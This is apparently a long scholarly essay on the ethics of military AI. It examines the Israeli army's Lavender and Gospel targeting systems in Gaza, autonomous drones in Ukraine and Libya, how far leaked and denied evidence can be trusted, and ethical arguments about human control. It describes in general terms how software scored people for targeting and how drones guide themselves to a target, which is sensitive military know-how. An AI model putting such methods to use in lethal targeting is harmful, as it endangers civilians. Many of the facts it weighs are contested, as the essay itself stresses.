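The main figures on target output, including buildings, come from on-the-record statements. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army's AI-based targeting centre had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas in the past the army might produce 50 in a year. The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war, about 430 a day, compared with 1,500 in the 11 days of fighting in 2021. The attack totals do not show how many targets the Gospel had proposed.

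In an investigation carried by Fortune (2025), the Associated Press used internal company information to report that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than just before the October attack. This evidence does not depend on anonymous officers, but it measures only how much the military used the models and does not show that any of them chose a target.

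### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in a written statement that the "system" the newspaper had asked about is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

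The IDF also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful, and commanders to judge proportionality for each target separately, not by category. It said that the clear majority of the munitions it uses in strikes are precision-guided, and it "outright" rejected the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In the version published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF also called some of the claims "baseless in fact".

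A few days later, the IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about suspected Hamas targets (UPI, 2024). In a June article, the IDF (2024) named the Gospel as one of its tools and described such tools as big data processing, which it said militaries use worldwide.

The IDF's account and the officers' accounts conflict less than they first seem to. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls them "at least partially consonant". In both, software gathers and sorts the intelligence and a human approves the target. They differ on what the human did before approving it. The IDF was mostly describing its rules and the officers were describing their work, so both could be accurate if staff in a hurry ignored the rules. But the officers also said the army had told them they did not need to check the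 intelligence behind Lavender's choices, which contradicts the IDF's claim that its directives require an independent examination.

The statement's least convincing claim is that the army does not use software to predict who is a terrorist. In a February 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of data science and AI in Unit 8200, whom Abraham calls "Col. Yoav", described a tool that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants. He said the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, and he stressed that people make the final decisions.

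Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another system built on the same technology. Software that scores people by their likeness to known militants is used to predict who is a militant. The IDF could still be right on a narrow reading, because a score is not an identification and the army may have changed its tools after 2023.

### The data behind the tools

Human Rights Watch examined the data the Israeli army used in its tools, relying partly on material the army had posted online, apparently by mistake. In May 2024, it found data in the source code of the army's evacuation website for each of the 620 blocks into which the army had divided Gaza. The data included the number of attacks, the movements of civilians and the surnames of the largest extended families. The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census, and the recorded troop positions matched those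 of mid-November 2023.

Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or what the army used them for. The data resemble press descriptions of a map in the army's southern headquarters, on which officers tracked more than a million phones to see which areas had emptied. The army located those phones partly by triangulation, which estimates a phone's position from the masts it can connect to. Human Rights Watch thought this too imprecise to show where particular people are. Israel had also cut the power lines to Gaza, and bombing had damaged the phone network, so an area could look empty because its phones had lost power or signal.

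Where's Daddy? has a similar weakness if it relies on phones, because people in a war lend, swap and lose them. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, and the army then bombed that person at home with his family.

Abraham's sources said that the army estimated civilian deaths from equally weak data. The program took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, it counted ten residents as five. To save time, the army no longer watched the house to check. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. The formula could only lower the pre-war number, so it was least accurate for houses where displaced people had gathered.

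Human Rights Watch based its account of Lavender on the Unit 8200 officer's lecture, which described a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with a group of people the army already believes to be militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, because nobody has established whether they are militants. The algorithm learns which traits the first group shares and looks for those traits in the rest of the population. Developers can therefore train a model without a list of confirmed civilians, but errors in the original group carry over into the results. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on them will tend to mark other people whose calling patterns resemble a civil defence worker's.

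The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch argued that scoring a whole population reverses this presumption, because it treats people as possible targets based on behaviour that is often harmless, such as changing phones. The objection is strongest if nobody investigates further once a person's score is high enough. Human Rights Watch could not establish how often that happened. Without access to Lavender, it could not know exactly which traits the tool uses, and it could not document when the army used the tools or what other intelligence its officers used alongside them.

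### Speed and accuracy

Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that such software could have made targeting more careful. Models can sift far more intelligence than people can and attach a probability to each identification. An analyst who understood where that probability came from could then look for confirmation from a different kind of source, such as an informant. If the army also set a high probability threshold, fewer civilians would end up on the list. Sylvia concludes that Israel instead used its systems to expand and speed up the targeting cycle.

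One of Sylvia's reasons was the number of targets, which made it unlikely that people had analysed each one thoroughly. Another was that the army showed no sign of learning from its strikes. A model can improve in use only if somebody finds its errors and corrects it. Abraham's sources said that the army no longer made its usual checks after strikes on junior militants, so officers often did not know how many people had died or whether the target was among them. If that is true, the army was not collecting the information it needed to measure Lavender's errors.

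Sylvia's case draws heavily on Abraham's reporting, and Sylvia wrote that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. But there is other evidence that the army wanted speed. Two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post, in a story republished by the NZ Herald, that the army used the Gospel to refill its target bank quickly and keep the campaign going without a break. A source who worked in the army's targeting centre told +972 Magazine that his superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. The IDF itself advertised the Gospel's speed, though it also said the system led to precise strikes with minimal harm to non-combatants.

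None of this proves that speed made the targets less accurate, because Abraham's sources gave no figure for how often analysts were wrong when they worked without the software. The old population figures and the crude formula for counting people in a house are reasons to doubt the army's estimates of civilian deaths, though Sylvia saw no reason to doubt them, given how good Israeli intelligence is.

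### What the software did and what commanders decided

According to the sources, the software scored people, proposed buildings as targets, signalled when someone came home and estimated how many civilians would die. Commanders decided how to use those outputs, and several of their decisions had little to do with AI.

In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, because such a strike often kills the whole family. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. It attacked these men at home because they were easier to find there. For junior militants it used unguided bombs, which can bring down a whole house, to save more expensive ones. It set how many civilians officers were allowed to kill and relaxed the checks. One source said that, on his own initiative, he had added about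 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of attacks had dropped.

The choice of buildings also depended on policy. The IDF counted 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days of the war as "power targets", its term for high-rises and public buildings such as banks and universities. Intelligence officers who had previously worked on such strikes told +972 Magazine that the purpose was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The IDF said the buildings contained Hamas headquarters and other military assets. If the officers are right, the harm to civilians was not an error, and a more accurate program would have helped the army find more of these buildings.

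A rough calculation shows how much of the harm a perfect Lavender would have prevented. A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and Lavender is wrong about ten of the 100 men. The strikes kill 1,000 bystanders and the ten misidentified men, or 1,010 civilians in total. If Lavender had made no mistakes, the army would have bombed 90 houses and killed 900 civilians. The other 110 deaths, about 11 per cent, result from Lavender's errors. The rest result from the decision to bomb militants at home and to accept ten civilian deaths for each. A.'s figure of ten was an illustration, not a measured average, but the share of deaths caused by errors stays close to the error rate whenever the number of bystanders is large.

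Abraham's summary misleadingly attributes thousands of deaths to "the AI program's decisions". The officers he quotes said the program made a list and the army decided to bomb the people on it at home. If critics blame the algorithm, the army can respond by fixing it without changing the rules that allowed most of the killing.

Still, the order to attack every member of Hamas's military wing would have been hard to carry out without Lavender, because the army did not know who most of the junior members were. Staff had previously gone through a long process to prove that one man was a senior militant and find his home, which they could do for a few dozen people but not for tens of thousands. Lavender removed that limit, which had protected many families, intentionally or not.

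Sylvia argued that any failure to tell fighters from civilians "must be blamed solely on human choices". Human Rights Watch similarly holds the owners, developers and users of such systems responsible. Both are right about blame, since people also chose the training data and the threshold. But Lavender helped cause the deaths, because it made possible a policy that the army could not have carried out by hand.

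B. defended relying on software with an argument like Arkin's, that machines do not kill out of anger. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". But A. and D., another of Abraham's sources, both used the word "revenge" to describe the mood in the army after 7 October, and D. thought the rules on civilian deaths were so permissive that they too had an element of revenge.

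## How far can ethics rest on leaked and denied evidence?

Philosophers who write about AI in Ukraine and Gaza cannot check most of the facts they rely on. Their knowledge of Gaza comes mainly from anonymous Israeli officers and from the army, which denies part of what those officers said. Their knowledge of Ukraine comes mainly from companies that make drones and from officials who hold the wreckage of Russian ones. Ethical arguments can still use this evidence, but accusing a particular army requires much better evidence than defending a principle about how armies should behave.

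### What anonymous officers can show

The six officers who spoke to Abraham had worked with AI-generated targets, so their accounts are good evidence of how long they looked at a name, what they had to check and what orders they had. The accounts are weaker evidence of how the whole army behaved, because each officer saw only part of it.

In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that when he has only testimony for a serious claim, he wants at least three people to confirm it, and he often finds four or five. He usually approaches sources himself, through one acquaintance after another. Some talk because they feel guilty, and others because they see nothing wrong with what they did. People with such different motives are unlikely to invent the same story. But sources who know each other may repeat the same rumours, so four confirmations can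 be weaker evidence than they seem.

He also said that most of what a source tells him over several hours never appears in print, and that his investigations focus on exposing war crimes. He calls the war a genocide. His six officers are therefore not a representative sample, though none of this makes the quotations inaccurate.

Military censorship creates another gap in the evidence. Israeli law requires +972 Magazine to submit new information on security matters before publication, and forbids it to reveal what the censor cut. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the sources did not know a missing detail or the censor removed it. The censor's approval is not evidence that the rest is accurate, because the office checks only for secrets.

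Abraham pointed out that larger newspapers later confirmed some of his reporting. He said the New York Times confirmed that officers had authority to kill up to 20 civilians along with a low-ranking militant. Commanders gave that order, so one of the better-supported parts of the Lavender story is not about software. The Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished also found that the army's most senior officers had begun a fierce debate about the quality of AI-gathered intelligence years before the war. This makes the officers' complaints more plausible but does not confirm that anyone approved a target in 20 seconds.

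### What a manufacturer's word can show

Drone makers know what their products can do, but they also profit if customers believe their claims. Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the "Terminator" test is unusual because he said the drones were not his company's, so he had less to gain from it but may also have known less. He gave his name, and the test he described did not fit well with the policy Ukrainian officials were defending at the same event, so the story does not look like official propaganda. But his is a single account, given two years later, and no outsider has seen footage, orders or the drones.

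Headline writers stated the claim more firmly than the evidence supported. Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* relied on the same New Scientist interview as the other reports. Small Wars Journal wrote in June 2026 that a manufacturer "has confirmed" the deaths, but an article it published in August qualified them with "if confirmed".

Much the same had happened in 2021 after a report by the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya. The panel wrote that in 2020, as the Tripoli government's forces drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar, his convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or" by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. It added that these weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

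The panel's wording does not establish that a drone attacked people autonomously, although news outlets soon reported that one might have done so for the first time. Because the panel wrote "or", it is unclear which weapons did the hunting, and "remotely" suggests that people may have been steering them. The remark about data links describes only what the Kargu-2 could do, and the panel did not attribute any death to a Kargu-2 acting alone. STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator tells it to, although the company had advertised the drone's machine learning.

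### What wreckage can show

Wreckage is better evidence of what a weapon could do than testimony is, because other people can examine it again. The fullest account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Air defence commanders first guessed that the drones were autonomous because the drones had Nvidia computers and no antennas. Ukrainian officials say that further investigation confirmed this.

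The hardware alone does not prove that the software chose targets. According to The Insider, Ukraine's military intelligence also reported finding the same type of computer in a Russian cruise missile. A drone can use one just to navigate, by comparing the ground with stored images, and a drone with no antenna might be flying to fixed coordinates. The claim that this drone was looking for propane tanks therefore depends on its code, which only Ukrainian investigators are known to have read.

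Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russia as reckless and in showing that Western electronics still reach Russian factories. But it could settle much of the doubt by giving a foreign laboratory a copy of the code. The code would still show only which objects the software could recognise. Unless the computer also kept a record of the flight, nobody could tell what the drone was tracking when it hit the wall.

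Of the four cases, Zaporizhzhia has the best evidence about the machine, and Lavender has the best evidence about how people used one. Both could become clearer, since code and army records can be kept and inspected. The Terminator test and the Kargu-2 attacks may never be resolved, because nobody has shown that any record exists of what the software did.

### What the Israeli denial denies

The IDF published its fullest reply in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. In it, the IDF rejects as "completely false" the claims that its systems use AI to select targets autonomously and that it uses them to strike targets in breach of international law.

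The officers who spoke to Abraham said that people approved the targets, sometimes in seconds. The army could therefore truthfully deny that software selects its targets even if the officers' account of these approvals is accurate. The second denial is a legal conclusion, so it doesn't show which of the underlying facts the army rejects.

Other passages do contradict the officers. The IDF says that an analyst always identifies the target, and that a person's presence in the Lavender database cannot be the sole basis for treating him as a terrorist. Abraham's sources said that for suspected junior militants they had to check only that the voice was a man's. If the IDF means its analysts always did more than this, one account is wrong. But the reply, like the army's first statement, mostly describes rules. It refers to the regulations "in force", which may not be those that applied in the first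 weeks of the war.

The IDF does not answer the officers' most damaging numerical claims with figures of its own. It does not say how long analysts spent on each target, how many people were in Lavender, what its error rate was or how many civilian deaths a commander could accept. It does not mention Where's Daddy? at all. Armies have ordinary reasons to keep such numbers secret, so this silence is not an admission.

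In its reply, the IDF also says that the Gospel suggests objects more likely to have a military connection, and that Lavender "complements existing processes" for telling militants from civilians. By the IDF's own account, then, both tools influence whom or what analysts investigate.

The IDF has also narrowed its denial. In April 2024 it said it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. The later reply omits that claim and denies only that the IDF's tools select targets on their own. The narrower denial is more consistent with the Unit 8200 colonel's 2023 lecture on ranking people by their similarity to known militants. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* notes that an Israeli intelligence official boasted in 2021 of winning the first "AI war".

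### Arguing when the facts are in dispute

Many ethicists argue that if the officers' account is right, their approval was nominal and the army failed to take proper precautions. This conditional argument can be sound even if the account is false. Sylvia, for example, wrote for RUSI that the army's apparent preference for speed, "if true", showed carelessness at best and a systematic devaluation of Palestinian lives at worst.

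A conditional argument does not show that anyone did wrong until someone shows that its condition is met, and writers tend to forget the "if". The philosopher Kozlovski (2024) declined to vouch for Abraham's account at the start of *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target*, but later wrote without that caution that the army's "reckless reliance on Lavender was done in full awareness" of the errors such systems make. Writers can avoid this by asking how much certainty each conclusion needs. Convicting an officer requires proof of what he did, but a realistic chance that armies do not check targets properly is enough to justify making them record how they check.

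Kozlovski also treated the account as a realistic hypothetical. He wrote that even if Abraham is wrong, the story is still a frightening illustration of how armies may soon use such software. A hypothetical is a good way to look for weaknesses in a procedure before anyone adopts it, but it cannot show how often something happens or how urgent it is. Kozlovski concluded that campaigners against killer robots may have misjudged which kind of AI is the more immediate threat. This claim about the real world loses most of its support if Abraham's story is false. Lavender would then be no better as evidence than Sparrow's imaginary bomber, and anyone using the example would also be accusing real people of something they had not done.

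Others try to argue only from facts that neither side disputes. The Lieber Institute's *Israel* (2024), an article by legal scholars subtitled "Beyond the Headlines", started from what Israeli officials had acknowledged. Sylvia's argument from the number of strikes also relied partly on undisputed facts.

This method lets the accused exclude any fact by denying it. It also rewards secrecy. Some Israeli soldiers talk to journalists, who can publish much of what they hear. Outsiders know about Russia's autonomous drones largely because some of them crashed without exploding. An army whose weapons always explode and whose soldiers never talk would appear to have done nothing wrong. The number of known cases is therefore a poor measure of which army behaves worst.

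Outsiders can also easily mistake a lack of public information for a lack of effort. Sylvia saw no indication that the IDF corrected its models while they were in use. Yet the Unit 8200 colonel had said that his unit updated its system about 150 times during the 2021 operation, according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, though those updates may not have corrected wrong identifications.

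The most cautious option is to withhold judgement until the army opens its systems to inspection. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, urged this in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), warning against "jumping to conclusions". But he also said that if things were going wrong, the cause was bad human rules and not malfunctioning machines, which nobody could know without the access he was asking for.

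Waiting also lets the army decide when anyone may judge it. It may never grant access, and meanwhile it can keep using the software. Courts face a similar problem when one party holds all the evidence, and they may presume that whatever that party withholds would hurt its case. That presumption is too strong for an army with real secrets to protect, but an army that refuses even a confidential inspection by a neutral expert deserves less benefit of the doubt.

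### How framing divided the experts

Better facts would not have ended the disagreement. The Lieber Institute's *Israel-Hamas 2024 Symposium* (2024) includes a survey by Klaudia Klonowska, a doctoral candidate in international law, of how experts responded to the reports about the Gospel and Lavender. She found that some asked whether people had done their duty, with or without AI, while others asked whether the technology itself had made that duty harder to carry out.

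The IDF had not disclosed how long its reviews of targets took, and experts who considered the human role drew different conclusions. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan stressed that several other authorities examine a target after the software suggests it. Richard Moyes worried that people become "cogs in a mechanized process". Records of the reviews could show which view was closer to the truth.

The dispute about technology is harder to test that way. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic argued that AI targeting systems are built for speed and scale, and that this will always make moral and legal restraint difficult. Evidence that Israeli officers had checked targets carefully would be a counterexample to the strongest form of that claim, but its defenders could reply that the pressure for speed and scale remained and the officers had resisted it. Klonowska also traced part of the disagreement to how much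 each writer trusted human judgement in war.

She thought both groups had largely ignored the engineers. Somebody decided whose data to label "Hamas operative" when training Lavender, and somebody decided that 90 per cent accuracy was good enough. She wanted more research on what the technology itself changes, and warned against assuming that software can replace an analyst without changing the outcome. Her survey covers selected commentaries, so it shows which positions experts took but not how many held each one.

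### Which ethical claims survive

If Abraham's sources were wrong and Israeli analysts examined every target with care, the charges that their approval was nominal and that the army knowingly acted on unchecked lists would fail. It would still be true that a person who approves an attack must have the time and information to refuse it. The objection to accepting 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant would also stand, provided the later reporting on that order is right, because the objection does not depend on how the army found the man.

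If the Zaporizhzhia drone was flying to stored coordinates, it would not be an example of an autonomous weapon, but the moral case against sending an explosive drone at a petrol station in a city would be just as strong. If the Terminator test never took place and every Kargu-2 in Libya had a pilot, philosophers would lose their best-known examples of machines that chose and killed people. The objections to such machines would again be mostly about what would be wrong if armies used them.

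Some claims remain uncertain even if all the witnesses told the truth. Officers can testify that Lavender helped them find more people to attack, but not to how much of Gaza the army would have destroyed without it. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute, concluded that it is "impossible to say" whether the destruction would have been the same without AI.

The case for requiring records is the same whichever side is right. A log of what Israeli analysts read, and for how long, would support the IDF's account if they examined every suggestion and the officers' account if they did not. A neutral inspector could check the log without publishing any of the intelligence.

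## Do the old objections apply to drones that finish an attack alone?

The objections from before 2022 have little force against a drone that steers itself into a target its pilot has marked, but much more against one that searches an area for people to attack. When people choose a site and software chooses what to hit there, as apparently happened in Zaporizhzhia, the morality of the attack depends mostly on which site they chose.

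In the table, "weak" means that the objection applies no more to the drone than to a shell or an older guided missile.

| What people pick | Responsibility gap | Dignity objection | Danger to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | Weak: the pilot chose it | Weak: a person decided on this attack | Moderate: nobody can stop the attack once the link fails |
| The site | Weak: planners chose the place and the kind of object | Weak if the software seeks objects, strong if it seeks people | Strong in a city, weak at an isolated base |
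| The area | Moderate: depends on how narrow the limits are | Strong if the software seeks people, weaker if it seeks vehicles | Strong unless civilians have left |

### When the link fails after lock-on

In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues point out that manufacturers sell two kinds of software as "last-mile" autonomy. One makes the final choice of target within narrow limits that people have set, and the other takes over only if the operator loses the link. They argue that the problems with both are generally limited to reliability, predictability and mistaken targets.

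The old objections about responsibility and dignity don't seem to apply when a pilot chooses the target and the drone finishes the attack alone. A pilot who marks a truck has decided on that attack as fully as if he had steered the drone all the way. If the truck turns out to be an ambulance, he has to explain why he marked it.

A pilot may be unable to change his mind once the drone is flying alone. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the human contribution often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the pilot marks a car three kilometres away and immediately loses the link, the drone flies alone for almost two minutes. In that time a bus may pull up beside the target, or a soldier may drop his rifle and raise his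 hands. The software may also lose the target and steer into something else, as the Russian Lancet's did.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A pilot without a link to the drone can neither see these problems nor cancel the attack, so the moral question is whether he should have started an attack that he might be unable to stop.

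Armies routinely start attacks they cannot call back. The philosopher Wood (2026) points out that nobody thinks long-range artillery or anti-tank mines are inherently wrong just because their users cannot call them back. The same goes for fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves after launch. Some older missiles even choose among targets. Wood and colleagues mention an American anti-ship missile that can select a particular vessel from a group.

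The comparison with a shell leaves out that a shell flies to a place, while a drone with terminal guidance follows an object. If a truck drives into a crowded market after launch, a shell lands on the road where the truck was, but a drone follows it into the market. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 18 seconds and two kilometres in two minutes. The pilot has to consider everyone the truck might reach before the drone hits it, so marking a vehicle from far away is much riskier near a town than on an empty stretch of the front.

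Terminal guidance also lets a drone continue its attack after jamming cuts its link, when it would otherwise usually miss. Manufacturers could program drones to break off when the link fails, but a drone would still come down somewhere with its explosive. Breaking off would be safer only if the drone could reach open ground.

Some experts go further and argue that future weapons should be required to have AI, according to Kramer, because a weapon that can see is safer than a bomb or shell that falls blindly. Terminal guidance, as its makers and users describe it, looks for the marked target and not for reasons to spare it. It may still endanger fewer bystanders than a salvo of shells, because one small charge hits a truck instead of several large ones landing around it. The experts could turn out to be right, but the guidance would also have to recognise a child beside the truck and turn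 away.

Whether any of this works depends on error rates that manufacturers seldom publish. A South Korean firm advertises an anti-tank missile that can lock onto targets by itself in an emergency, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculated that these frames would make about nine hours of cinema film, or under four hours at the frame rate of many computer programs, and doubted that this was enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since an algorithm learns more from well-chosen still images than from consecutive frames of a film. But a commander still needs to know how often the missile mistakes a bus for a tank in the place where it will be fired, and the number of frames does not show that.

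### Can limits set in advance amount to control?

Wood defends off-the-loop weapons, which nobody can guide or stop after launch. He objects to the demand that humans control every attack because it amounts to a ban on these weapons. It would also forbid missile defences that armed forces have used for decades and that have to react faster than a person can. He thinks the important question is whether people set the rules that the weapon follows.

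Commanders can limit the harm a drone does even when it finishes an attack alone. A drone carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and a drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Commanders can also choose where and when to launch it. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it over the fields at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are out. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks.

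Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and launches a weapon that can do it. Wood argues that each hit carries out the soldier's decision, even though the soldier never saw the vehicles. Wood calls such a weapon *will-extending*. With a *will-offloading* system, people hand over the judgement itself, and his main example is a decision-support tool whose users defer to its advice. By this test, an officer who approves whatever his screen recommends may have less control than one who carefully plans the launch of an autonomous weapon.

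Wood accepts that the weapon may still hit a bulldozer. He compares this to a soldier throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier knows that civilians may be inside, but if they die, nobody would conclude that he had no control over the grenade. For Wood's argument to hold, users must understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it is likely to do, and the weapon must not keep learning after launch. Wood also assumes that users are trying to obey the law. He adds that he has shown only that such weapons can be under human control, not that armies ought to use them.

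Carey's article for the Lieber Institute proposes a way to record such decisions. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, each with a risk rating and a maximum level of autonomy that applies for a limited time. In a cell without civilians or friendly troops, a drone certified for the task could find and attack targets on its own. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and any other would need a person to decide. The drone would store the map, so it could follow these limits without a communications link, and it would switch to its most restrictive mode when it crossed a boundary or the time ran out. If it killed the wrong people, investigators could ask who had classified the cell and whether the drone should have been certified.

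This is a good answer to the responsibility gap, because a specific person is responsible for each decision. It protects civilians only if that person knows where the civilians are, and Carey admits that keeping the map accurate as the battle moves is the hard part. He cites estimates that drones have made movement close to suicidal in a belt 15 to 25 kilometres deep on each side of the Ukrainian front. That belt contains villages, and it is hard to find out who still lives in them.

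The alleged "Terminator" test near Bakhmut shows that knowing who is responsible for an attack does not settle whether it was acceptable. Small Wars Journal reports that the ten drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. If so, they carried out the will of whoever launched them, and that person is responsible for every death. That person also willed the death of any medic, wounded soldier or returning villager who happened to be there. However much control the sender had, the attack was indiscriminate if any such people could have been in the area. If none could have been, it was much like shelling an enemy trench without an observer, which armies do regularly.

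Wood's tank example also suits his argument unusually well, because a working tank in enemy hands is always a military target and few civilians own anything like it. A soldier, however, becomes protected the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Limits on where and when a drone may attack cannot account for this, since they are fixed before launch and he may surrender seconds before impact. Artillery cannot respond to his surrender either, but it does not single him out and follow him. An area-hunting drone may come close enough to film his raised hands without recognising that he is surrendering.

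### Is it worse if software chooses the victim?

Other philosophers hold that letting an algorithm choose whom to harm changes the moral character of the harm, even if fewer people die. They argue that someone who kills an innocent person normally violates the victim's right not to be killed because he had a duty not to do it. Software has no duties, so if the choice really was the software's own, the victim seems merely unlucky, like someone struck by lightning, which is hard to believe of a person killed by a weapon.

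On this view, programming the weapon to behave as if it had duties is not enough, because moral agents recognise moral reasons, weigh them in situations nobody prepared them for, and care about getting the answer right. People owe it to one another to leave such judgements to agents who can want to do the right thing. This is also a reason not to appoint a psychopath as a judge, even one who knows the law perfectly.

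The same philosophers also argue that drones should meet a stricter standard than soldiers do. A soldier who shoots a civilian may be partly excused because he was terrified and had no time to think, but a drone feels no fear, and its programmers had time to think. This is a problem for Riesen, who thought autonomous weapons need only match the average performance of weapons with a human in the loop. An excuse reduces the blame a soldier deserves, but it does not make his mistake an acceptable benchmark for a machine.

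The weakness of the argument is that civilians mostly care about staying alive. If a drone halved their risk of dying, more of them would die under a standard that kept it out of use. The argument's defenders partly concede this. They think that, other things being equal, it is better if someone can answer for a wrongful death, but that it would be perverse to prefer more deaths just so that somebody can be blamed. They also note that victims can be owed compensation even if nobody is to blame.

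Wood argues that machines never decide anything and only run processes, so there is no choice to delegate. His opponents assume, for the sake of argument, that the system's agency is its own. Both sides could make progress by asking what the software has to work out. Whether a target is a tank is a question of fact, and a person has already made the moral judgement that tanks in this area may be destroyed tonight. But to tell whether a man has stopped fighting, the software has to interpret what he is doing, which used to be a soldier's job. No person has then made that judgement about him, whether the result is called a decision or an output.

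The dignity argument therefore has force against drones that search an area for people to attack, but little against terminal guidance, because the pilot has judged the particular target. Drones that hunt vehicles are an intermediate case. A tank's crew may die without anyone having considered them, but so may soldiers who drive over an anti-tank mine, and anyone who thinks dignity forbids these drones should also object to the mines.

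### Accepting responsibility in advance

Wood tries to show that users can foresee enough to be responsible. Another proposal, the "moral gambit", is based on the premise that they sometimes cannot. Blaming someone for an outcome is normally fair only if they intended it, caused it and understood what their action might lead to. Nobody meets these conditions for everything an unpredictable weapon does. An army could hold a senior officer responsible because of his rank, but that risks making him a scapegoat.

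In a moral gambit, the people who design and use the weapon accept responsibility beforehand for whatever it does, including what they could not foresee, and hope that nothing goes wrong. Nobody can order them to accept this responsibility, and it does not come with the job. They must know how the weapon works and where it is likely to fail. Armies therefore have to buy software that people can understand, keep records of its development, and audit its use.

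The philosophers who proposed this allow it only for non-lethal weapons. They argue that a person may risk his own reputation and conscience, but with a lethal weapon he risks other people's lives. Civilians have not agreed to that risk. Enemy soldiers accept that they may be killed deliberately, but not because a weapon did something nobody intended.

The claim about soldiers is doubtful, since they also die when a shell lands in the wrong trench, and few would say that the gunner wronged them. The claim about civilians is stronger, but it has a limit. Every commander who fires near civilians risks their lives, and the rules of war allow this if the expected harm is not excessive. He can do this fairly only if he can estimate that harm. Launching a drone is therefore an ordinary risk if testers have measured how often it goes wrong in similar conditions. Without those measurements, accepting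 blame afterwards does not make the launch fair to the people he put in danger.

The gambit also has to be voluntary, which is difficult in a war. Ukrainian soldiers reportedly decide on each mission whether to switch guidance on, so they have some choice. But a pilot whose unit is under attack and whose unguided drones keep failing is not really free to refuse, and he probably knows little about how the software was trained.

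### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

If the Ukrainian investigators are right, people chose the site of the attack that killed three civilians, and software chose the aim point, probably a propane tank. Changing one at a time can separate the site's contribution to the deaths from the software's.

If a pilot had marked the propane tank himself, the attack would still have sent an explosive at a gas container on a civilian site, among people who had nothing to do with the war. If it had succeeded, it might have killed more of them. A petrol station can be a lawful target if it supplies an army, but nobody has reported that this one did. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres while testing its autonomous drones, and that the reason was unclear.

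If the same drone, with the same software, had flown at a fuel store on an isolated military base and hit a wall, the result would have been a failed attack on a lawful target. The real attack was therefore wrong almost entirely because of the choice of site.

Autonomy may still have helped to cause these deaths. A pilot with a working link might have flown around the building that the drone hit, or turned away on seeing people running for shelter. Experimenting over a city was also wrong. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Meduza reports that they came in waves. Those who ordered the tests exposed residents to a system whose faults they were presumably still discovering. That wrong involves autonomy, but people committed it, and testing an unproven missile there would be just as reckless.

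None of the three older objections fits this case well. There is no responsibility gap, because officers chose the station and ordered the flights, and programmers taught the software what to look for. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". In Wood's terms, it extended the will of its users, who wanted to hit a petrol station. The dignity objection does not fit either, because no person or machine selected Tetiana Bubynets or the two men as targets. They died much as people die when a shell falls short. They were still wronged, because nobody had any right to send explosives into their neighbourhood.

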